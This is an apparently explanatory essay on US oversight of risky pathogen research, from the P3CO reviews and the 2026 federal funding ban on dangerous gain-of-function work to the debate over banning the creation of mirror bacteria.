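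Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues that when a calculation produces a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is mistaken, and the true risk in that case is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, about 3,000 times his upper estimate. More precise estimates of vaccine efficacy would hardly change this figure.

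Outside estimates of the chance of spread without special precautions were closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, cited one study that gave 5% to 15% and another that gave 1% to 30% for an outbreak starting on crowded public transport. Fouchier replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that such calculations are not valid grounds for restricting a line of research. The same objection would apply to his own figure of 33 billion years, which he had used to argue for restarting the work.

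The government commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon could compare modified viruses with natural strains and identify the changes that would make an escape worse, but data on human error in laboratories were too poor for it to predict how often escapes would happen. These comparisons were enough to rank experiments by relative risk, and a month later NSABB recommended extra review for only a small subset of gain-of-function research. They could not show whether the riskiest experiments were worth doing, because that depends on the absolute probability of an escape.

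### How P3CO worked

In January 2017 the White House published guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. HHS adopted its own version in December, which ended the pause for the research it funded. Other departments never did, so the pause continued to apply to them.

The procedure began after ordinary scientific review, when the funding agency's staff looked for proposals that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Natural strains did not count, and work on surveillance or vaccine production was exempt. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, a programme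 officer flagged possible cases and a committee decided which to refer.

A group of HHS officials then reviewed each project that an agency had referred. HHS required the group to cover fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. It assessed the project against eight criteria:

- independent experts have found the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
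- the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks;
- no safer method could answer the same question equally well;
- the investigator and institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents;
- the researchers will communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding arrangements allow continuing oversight;
- the research is ethically justifiable.

The group sent its recommendation to the funding agency, which made the final decision and added any safety conditions to the grant. Epstein describes a refusal as final under the White House guidance, but GAO found that the HHS group's recommendations were not binding.

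None of the criteria set a maximum probability of escape, so reviewers could judge the risk justified without saying how large they thought it was or choosing between Lipsitch's numbers and Fouchier's. The benefits only had to be "potential". Epstein thought this could have let a possible gain in knowledge justify almost any risk if the second criterion had not required a credible pandemic threat.

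### Four reviews in seven years

HHS reviewed four projects under P3CO between 2018 and 2024. Two were bird flu projects from before the pause, and HHS approved both in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. The third, submitted in 2019, also involved influenza. The review group found it acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. HHS reviewed the fourth in 2024 and did not approve it.

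Review seems to have had some effect, since none of the four projects went ahead as proposed. It is harder to explain why so few were reviewed. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, most of this research never reached the reviewers.

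A likely cause, according to GAO, was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance on applying them and told staff to refer doubtful cases. In the break-even model, a dangerous project that the funder fails to refer counts as a false approval, however good the reviewers are.

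The best-known dispute over referral concerned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where NIH funded work that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the grant fell outside both the pause and P3CO, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. This simpler kind of conditional permission did not require the funder to forecast the result, but it relied on the researchers to report it. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced it. There is no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or in nature.

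HHS did not disclose who was on its review group or how they applied the criteria. Officials told GAO they wanted to protect confidential proposals and candid discussion, and that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in such research. GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought HHS could at least publish the reviewers' qualifications and explain its method. By December 2025, HHS had still neither released the information nor defined the phrase, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) had called for HHS to publish each review before the work began and for senior officials to sign each approval.

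### Benefits, alternatives and consent

The ferret experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?"* (Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale, 2014) argued that this knowledge would help the world prepare with better treatments, vaccines and surveillance. CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. Fouchier added that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, a risk of roughly 3% a year. Even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory would have to work for 33 to 330 years to create as much pandemic risk as occurs naturally in one year.

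That comparison favours the research only if it makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly, and the evidence that it does is weak. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The 2009 strain lacked one of the mutations that experts treat as a warning sign, so anyone relying on that mutation might have dismissed the strain.

They also argued that one of Fouchier's safety arguments weakened his case for the research. If three in four strains adapted to ferrets are mild in people, the risk falls to a quarter, but three in four warnings based on those strains will be wrong. GAO's 2023 report credited this type of research with helping to produce flu vaccines, but its 2026 report found no broad agreement on how far gain-of-function research of concern had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

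Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the experiments should be compared with what else the same money could buy, such as safer laboratory studies, surveillance or better vaccines. Casadevall and his co-authors replied that the choice was not zero-sum, because public fear of pandemic flu might bring in extra money for both the experiments and the alternatives. This answers the budget objection, but extra money does not make the dangerous experiments safer.

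The ethical case for a ban also depends on safer alternatives. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research ethics, which allows experiments that endanger life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. The 2016 ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that Lipsitch and his co-authors knew the code was about human research subjects, but thought its principles applied to risky research more widely. Unlike laboratory workers, who choose to accept some danger, the people a pandemic would kill have not agreed to any. Charo made the related point at the National Academies workshop that everybody shares the risk, but the benefits go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in richer countries.

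A government can accept risks only on behalf of its own citizens. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that the acceptable level of risk was always a political question, and that scientists lost public trust by treating it as a technical one. Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* suggests making laboratories buy liability insurance, so that someone with money at stake has to estimate the risk. Reinsurers told him they would cover losses only up to the point where their own survival was threatened. Covid-19 cost an estimated $16 trillion, about 25 times the reinsurance market's capital. A legal cap on liability would make such a policy affordable, but victims of a severe pandemic would then bear nearly all the loss. If nobody will insure a piece of work, Pielke considers it a leading candidate for a ban.

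Opponents of a ban reply that gain-of-function research is too varied for one rule. A review of about 7,000 publications on adding or removing biological functions, described in Think Global Health, found that most gain-of-function work did not use the highest-risk pathogens or the animals most likely to infect people. This is a strong argument against banning gain-of-function research in general, but a weaker one against Lipsitch's proposal in Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* to stop only the creation of new flu strains that are both transmissible and virulent. He thought other paused work, such as adapting SARS and MERS viruses to laboratory animals, might be acceptable after an independent, quantitative review.

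### Three designs and the 2024 policy

Charo distinguished three ways to design a policy. A threshold defines a class of experiments to prohibit or give special attention. A case-by-case approach weighs the risks and benefits of each project, probably when researchers apply for funding. Risk-based regulation bases requirements on experience with a type of research, a pathogen or a setting.

The 2014 pause used a threshold to stop experiments, while P3CO used one to select projects for case-by-case review. After Asilomar, NIH relaxed its rules largely on the basis of experience. Relaxing rules this way is much harder with enhanced flu viruses, because years without an escape are little evidence of how likely a very rare event is, and a single escape could be catastrophic.

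In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that kept P3CO's basic design. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, because Covid-19 had shown how much damage a less lethal virus could do. It also removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. An outcome now counted as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy still did not apply to privately funded research.

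It also dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein found this hard to explain. Reviewers still had to find that the benefits justified the risks, but a researcher could now argue that basic knowledge from an otherwise implausible virus might one day prove useful. Nobody can put a limit on such a benefit, so it could outweigh any estimated risk.

The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month the White House ordered a replacement, and in June NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In 2026 the government stopped funding such research altogether, as Infection Control Today (2026) reported.

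## The 2026 United States funding ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

Since July 2026, US policy has been to refuse federal funding for work like the bird flu projects that HHS approved in 2018 if it aims to make a pathogen more dangerous and could seriously harm society. This kind of research has therefore been subject first to project-by-project approval and then to a funding ban. The ban avoids some of the calculations that Fouchier and Lipsitch disagreed about, but for many experiments someone must still predict the result to determine whether the ban applies.

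### The executive order and the suspended projects

The change began with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which President Trump signed on 5 May, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Elsewhere, agencies were to suspend the funding at least until the White House science office had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Like the 2014 pause, this moratorium could end once the government met a procedural condition.

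NIH applied the order strictly. Agencies could make exceptions if they reported them, but NIH announced on 18 June, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), that it would not accept requests for exceptions. Grant holders had until 30 June to find and report any projects that NIH had missed.

By mid-July NIH had suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the part of the definition that covers drug resistance and evading detection. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others, it said, aimed to weaken the bacterium.

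The group wanted the grants restored, but a later article in *Science* gave similar numbers. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of that article, reports that 40 projects were still on hold in July 2026 and that about half involved tuberculosis. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with the viruses.

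The list was this long partly because NIH's leaders and staff disagreed about doubtful cases. NIAID staff had identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's selection inappropriate because the final decision on each project had to wait for the new policy. Treatment Action Group relays a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. He also flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

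These projects were in what Charo called the grey zone, and the default was now to stop them. If NIH's reviewers were right, roughly a quarter of the suspensions were false refusals. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so delaying research on it could lead to more deaths, although nobody can say how many lives any one study would save.

The science office missed its deadline of early September 2025. That month Britschgi (2025) reported in *Reason* magazine that biosafety advocates feared the administration was retreating from its promise of real restrictions. The government released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

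### What the policy forbids

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research meets two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
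- disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

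Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences".

The first test covers so much research that the policy relies heavily on the second to narrow it. P3CO applied only to pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people. Under the new policy, a biological agent can be any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. A plant scientist who breeds a fungicide-resistant fungus to study how resistance arises has achieved the third outcome, so whether the government may fund the work depends on its possible consequences.

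The policy's examples of sufficient harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could itself do damage, may also count. The harm only has to be something the research "could" lead to, and the policy sets no minimum probability.

The 2026 policy added the words "substantial risk". The executive order had covered only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. Researchers with another aim could have said they were not seeking a more dangerous pathogen, and nobody would have known whether they would achieve one until they had done the work. The new wording covers these experiments too, but the policy does not define "substantial risk".

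It does define a lower level of risk. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", a phrase carried over from the 2024 policy. Outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. Where the consequences for society could be serious enough, there are four possibilities:

| Relation of the experiment to a listed outcome | Federal funding |
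|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves it | Barred |
| Has a "substantial risk" of achieving it (undefined) | Barred |
| Has only the potential to achieve it | Allowed if a review body finds that the project is outside the ban |
| Could achieve it in theory, but is highly unlikely to | Allowed without special review |

In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Butler Snow calls the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research critical and warns that institutions will need a defensible way to tell them apart. An experiment with a 1 in 10 chance of making a virus more transmissible could be classified as either.

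### How potentially dangerous research gets funded

Anyone applying for federal life-science funding must decide whether the proposed research is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attest to that decision in writing. If it may be either, the researcher and a committee at the institution must write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the researcher applies. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the researcher and committee must complete a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

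The agency sends these to a single review body for the whole government, made up of officials and specialists in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement. The body has a target of 90 days to decide whether a project falls outside the ban and make a recommendation. The agency then decides whether to fund the project. Unlike HHS's secret P3CO panel, the body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

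Under P3CO, researchers could win approval by taking better precautions. The new risk plan must instead change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. Butler Snow stresses that no plan can authorise research that meets the ban's definition. Containment therefore matters much less than it did. An airtight cabinet makes an escape less likely, but it doesn't stop the virus inside from becoming more transmissible. At most, a researcher could argue that good containment rules out serious consequences for society.

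This gives the ban an advantage over P3CO, because reviewers under the ban mainly need to know what an experiment would do to the pathogen. They have less need to judge how well a laboratory's precautions would prevent an outbreak, which is what Fouchier and Lipsitch mostly disagreed about.

The new policy also makes it harder to avoid review unnoticed. Under P3CO, funders probably failed to refer many projects. Every proposal now has a signed statement, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year, though the policy sets no minimum.

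Researchers who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by their institution. The law firm Butler Snow adds that a false certification could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which prohibits using false statements to obtain government money.

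With penalties like these, researchers have good reason to refer every doubtful project, because referring a harmless one loses them only some months, while failing to refer a dangerous one could lose them five years of funding. The review body should therefore see more of the dangerous proposals than HHS did, but also many harmless ones, and some researchers may drop a good project to avoid the trouble.

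After the work starts, researchers must keep checking whether it may meet the definition of dangerous research. If an experiment may do so, they have to stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. They can be penalised for failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as for hiding it. Like the condition on the Wuhan grant, this rule can prevent further experiments, but the more dangerous organism may already exist by the time it applies.

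Agency heads can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days, if the research is critical to national security, or if it results directly from a declared public health or agricultural emergency and is necessary for the response. The research's potential benefits must also exceed its potential risks. Unlike the 2014 pause, which allowed exemptions for urgent work, the 2026 policy provides only for a faster review and does not specify what should happen to an urgent project that meets the definition of banned research.

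### Why the ban still needs a prediction

The ban is easiest to apply when the dangerous outcome is the purpose of the experiment, as it was in the ferret studies. A reviewer could see that aim in the proposal without predicting whether the experiment would succeed.

Most research on pathogens has some other aim. Suppose a team disables the genes of the tuberculosis bacterium one at a time to find out which ones help it survive an antibiotic. Many of the altered strains will probably be weaker, but one might be more resistant. The team cannot predict how likely that is because it does not know what the genes do. In the *Science* article that Huxiu translated, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they do it.

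P3CO's phrase "reasonably anticipated" raised the same difficulty, but if a funder overestimated a project's danger, the project went to a panel that could still approve it. Now a project that the review body wrongly finds to pose a substantial risk cannot receive federal funding unless the researchers redesign it.

A ban can avoid predictions if its drafters define the forbidden work by facts known before it starts. Some of NIH's 1976 prohibitions did this. Any biologist could tell whether an experiment used DNA from the smallpox virus. The 2026 policy deliberately moved from lists to a "risk-based approach". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the provision for doubtful cases because no set of lists can anticipate everything biologists might do. A list would indeed miss a newly discovered or newly designed pathogen, but to cover such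 pathogens, somebody has to judge what each experiment might produce.

The researcher's intended benefits can also affect whether the ban applies. According to a footnote to the definition, some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and "this potential positive benefit should be weighed against the negative societal consequences." The policy's table of banned and permitted research has almost the same footnote.

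On one reading, a project that would create a more dangerous virus is not "dangerous gain-of-function research" if its medical benefits are large enough. Two teams could then propose to make the same virus at the same risk, and only the team with no medical purpose would be refused. Read this way, the ban is partly a conditional permission, since a good enough case can get an experiment allowed. Under P3CO a panel weighed the benefits against the risks, but now researchers must do so first, when they decide what to attest about their own work.

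The policy can also be read more strictly. Its opening section describes "clear cases" of research whose potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and which nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". On this reading, the government has already weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments, and the footnote protects only ordinary vaccine research. But the footnote is not limited to ordinary vaccine research, and Casadevall and his colleagues defended even the ferret experiments by arguing that they would lead to better vaccines and treatments. Agencies will have to choose between the readings when they write their guidance.

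### Private and computational research

The ban is a condition of federal funding, so a company with its own laboratory and money can mostly ignore it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The executive order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, but the July 2026 policy still leaves the subject for an interagency group to explore.

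The government puts some indirect pressure on privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report any privately funded work of this kind every year. The government "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for it later. In the break-even model, private research raises *e*, the share of dangerous experiments that happen despite a ban, even though it breaks no rules.

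Purely computational research is also outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". A scientist may therefore use AI to design a new pathogen, but may not use federal money to make it if the result would fall under the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. It also describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening could stop someone from turning a design into an organism, regardless of who funds the work.

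### Support and criticism

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition on this research. He directs NIH, but before he got the job he wanted to take such decisions away from it. In *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, Nickels and Bhattacharya (2024) argued that scientists and NIH had a vested interest in the experiments they were judging. The single review body partly addresses that complaint, but the funding agencies will set it up, and it will normally see only the projects that researchers, institutions or agencies have flagged.

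In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya compared the new rules with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Bhattacharya wrote that Fermi went ahead only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up the city, and that federally funded researchers would now take the same care. The comparison supports conditional permission better than a ban, since Fermi ran his experiment once he was satisfied that it was safe. It also holds only if biologists can calculate the risk as reliably as Fermi did, and the dispute between Fouchier and Lipsitch suggests they can't.

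The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's definitions were broad, its penalties high and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It expected the ban to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. HHS says the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, preferred to make the research safer by investing in facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Such investment would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from using a published method to make a weapon.

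Wain-Hobson dismissed ASM's complaint about breadth as "nonsense", because most of the seven outcomes come from a well-known 2004 report on research that others could misuse. But a definition that is reasonable for oversight can be too broad for a funding ban. The older policies used such categories to select research for extra oversight, and mostly for a limited list of pathogens. The new policy uses them to decide what the government may not fund, and applies them to any biological agent.

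Gronvall went further than ASM, saying in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious disease. Wain-Hobson replied that NIH had no reason to want this, since it pays for the research. He may be right about the motive, but researchers who fear losing five years of funding could abandon useful work whatever NIH intended.

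Marc Lipsitch's criticism is harder to attribute to professional self-interest, since he had campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade. He told Reardon that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". He had once proposed a much narrower permanent ban, on creating certain flu strains, which a reviewer could apply to most proposals with far less argument over what counts as dangerous.

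### The wait for guidance

Much of this uncertainty could disappear once agencies explain how they will apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026) allowed 90 days for setting up the review body and 120 for publishing guidance. Those periods ended on 18 October and 17 November if counted from the policy's date, or on 26 October and 25 November if counted from its release. Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, which would extend that deadline to January 2027.

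News searches in early December 2026 found no announcement of the guidance or the review body, although an agency may have published something the press did not cover. NIH has said that projects suspended since 2025 will stay on hold until both are in place. By early December, the tuberculosis researchers had waited about 17 months, more than twice as long as the whole recombinant DNA moratorium, and the review of their projects could take another three months.

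## Mirror life: a call to stop before the first organism exists

The 2026 US policy bars the use of federal money to create mirror organisms, among other things. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about them in December 2024 thought that nobody could for at least ten years. Several of those scientists had spent part of their careers working towards making one.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA of right-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium kept by itself would work like an ordinary one, as long as its food was symmetrical or also reversed.

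Evolution proceeds in small steps, so it could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. A mirror organism could therefore come only from a laboratory, and there is no risk if no laboratory ever makes one. This makes the case for a ban simpler than it was for bird flu, which might start a pandemic no matter what virologists do.

### How the scientists changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The biologists hoped to learn how cells work and to use the bacteria to make drugs that the body would break down slowly. The foundation awarded $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota,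 was one of the recipients.

No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began investigating the dangers at about the same time, with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find the flaw, and none of them could. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of an immune response, which depend on receptors that are also handed.

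The result was a 299-page technical report and an article in *Science* by 38 scientists, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The scientists wrote that most of them had started out sceptical. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Scientists who judge their own field usually have an interest in continuing it. Some of the scientists here argued against their own research, which makes their judgement more credible, though they could all share the same mistake. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was also looking for catastrophic biological risks when it funded Esvelt. It later helped fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists founded and that has paid for much of the discussion since.

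### The risk in outline

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might not recognise mirror-image ones. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin or the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. This might happen in many animal and plant species.

The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on molecular shape, so mirror bacteria might have few natural enemies outside the body. They would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but Adamala and her co-authors think that symmetrical nutrients are common enough for them to grow in many environments. In the worst case that the group could not rule out, a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Doctors might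 protect some patients with new drugs, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean, so a release would probably be irreversible.

### Why approval on proof of safety would fail

Much of this argument is extrapolation. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, nobody can confirm without creating mirror bacteria whether they would spread unchecked or cause deadly infections in many species. A regulator who asked for that evidence would be asking for the experiment under review.

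Biologists could try Brenner's solution from Asilomar, a bacterium too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, for example by making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues reject the idea because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, or someone could remove it on purpose. Hardy strains of *E. coli* already existed in the 1970s, so making a feeble one brought nobody closer to a dangerous organism. With mirror life, the hard part is making any living cell, so a laboratory that made even a feeble one would have solved most of the problem for anyone who wanted to make a dangerous version.

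Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who also worked towards a mirror cell, expects that a drug company might one day promise completely safe mirror life and ask the public to trust its containment. Even if the company showed that its bacteria had not escaped so far, it could not show that nobody would ever re-engineer them.

The expected benefits are also small. Mirror bacteria might make mirror molecules cheaply, but chemists can make such molecules in other ways. Suppose a safe experiment in the break-even model is worth 0.06 units instead of 1, and the other figures stay the same as in the first example. The expected benefit per proposal is then 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.06, or about 0.048 units, which is less than the 0.05 units that a review costs. A ban would then be better even if reviewers never approved anything dangerous. People who think the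 benefits are this small can therefore support a ban without agreeing on how bad a release would be.

The proposed ban has an exit condition, and whoever wants to lift the ban must prove that the condition has been met. Researchers can gather some of the evidence without creating a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works on biosecurity there, wants laboratories to test next whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him as saying that this "shouldn't be hard". There is some reason to think immune systems would detect them, since certain sugar chains occur naturally in both mirror-image forms and the immune system can recognise either.

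But a reaction to a mirror molecule wouldn't prove that the body could clear a bacterium that keeps multiplying, and a result in mice would be weak evidence about insects or wheat. Such experiments could lower the estimated risk considerably without meeting the exit condition.

### Where to draw the line

Adamala and her co-authors would stop the work some way before a living organism, but leave most of the related chemistry alone.

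| Work | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules for research or medicine | No new restrictions |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most should continue |
| How immune systems react to mirror molecules | Consider international research programmes |
| A complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Prevent |
| A mirror organism, with or without built-in containment | Prevent |

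The permitted chemistry is already used in medicine. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. One of these medicines, etelcalcetide, treats a complication of kidney disease and consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, which the *Science* article does not mention by name. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the rest of the path to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that a large gap separates such tools from a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. However, another laboratory could copy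 the method without agreeing to that condition.

Five scholars, two of whom co-wrote the *Science* article, have proposed "stop and think" lines, where researchers would pause to deliberate. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, objected in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this would work only for people who follow rules. He argued that someone who wanted to cause mass death could not do the long and expensive groundwork alone, but might manage the last few steps if legitimate laboratories had published the rest. He therefore wanted research to stop far enough short of a mirror organism that such a person could not finish the work, even if that meant giving up some useful science.

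The break-even model used a fixed value for *e*, the share of dangerous experiments that happen despite a ban. For mirror life, *e* depends on what everyone else has published. Even a regulator that correctly approved only harmless precursor projects could raise *e* with each approval.

How much a ban gives up depends on where it starts. Banning complete mirror genomes gives up very little, since few people have a use for one besides making a mirror organism. Banning mirror ribosomes gives up a cheaper way of making drugs, and nobody seems to have estimated what that is worth. The gap between the ban and a living mirror organism can also narrow without any work on mirror life. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, an assembly of non-living parts of ordinary handedness that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Estimates in 2025 put the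 cost of making mirror microbes at about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. If those figures fall, a ban based on them will need to start at an earlier step.

### What institutions did next

Scientists discussed the risks of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester in 2025, and in Singapore in September 2026. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In a brief published in March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The Board asked for a global forum to agree on red lines, but neither its brief nor the UNESCO recommendation binds any government.

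Funders have more direct influence, because the work would be so expensive. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others could misuse. Privately funded work is still legal almost everywhere, though Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

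The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, which the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested and paid for. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the speakers said there and is not a finding by the Academies. The speakers disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature, and several thought there was too little evidence to judge. One wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop for a review, while another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

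### Doubts about the danger and the ban

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He also told Ornes that there are too many unknowns for a proper risk assessment. That uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side, because the outcome then depends on whether the research is allowed or banned by default. At the National Academies workshop, Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

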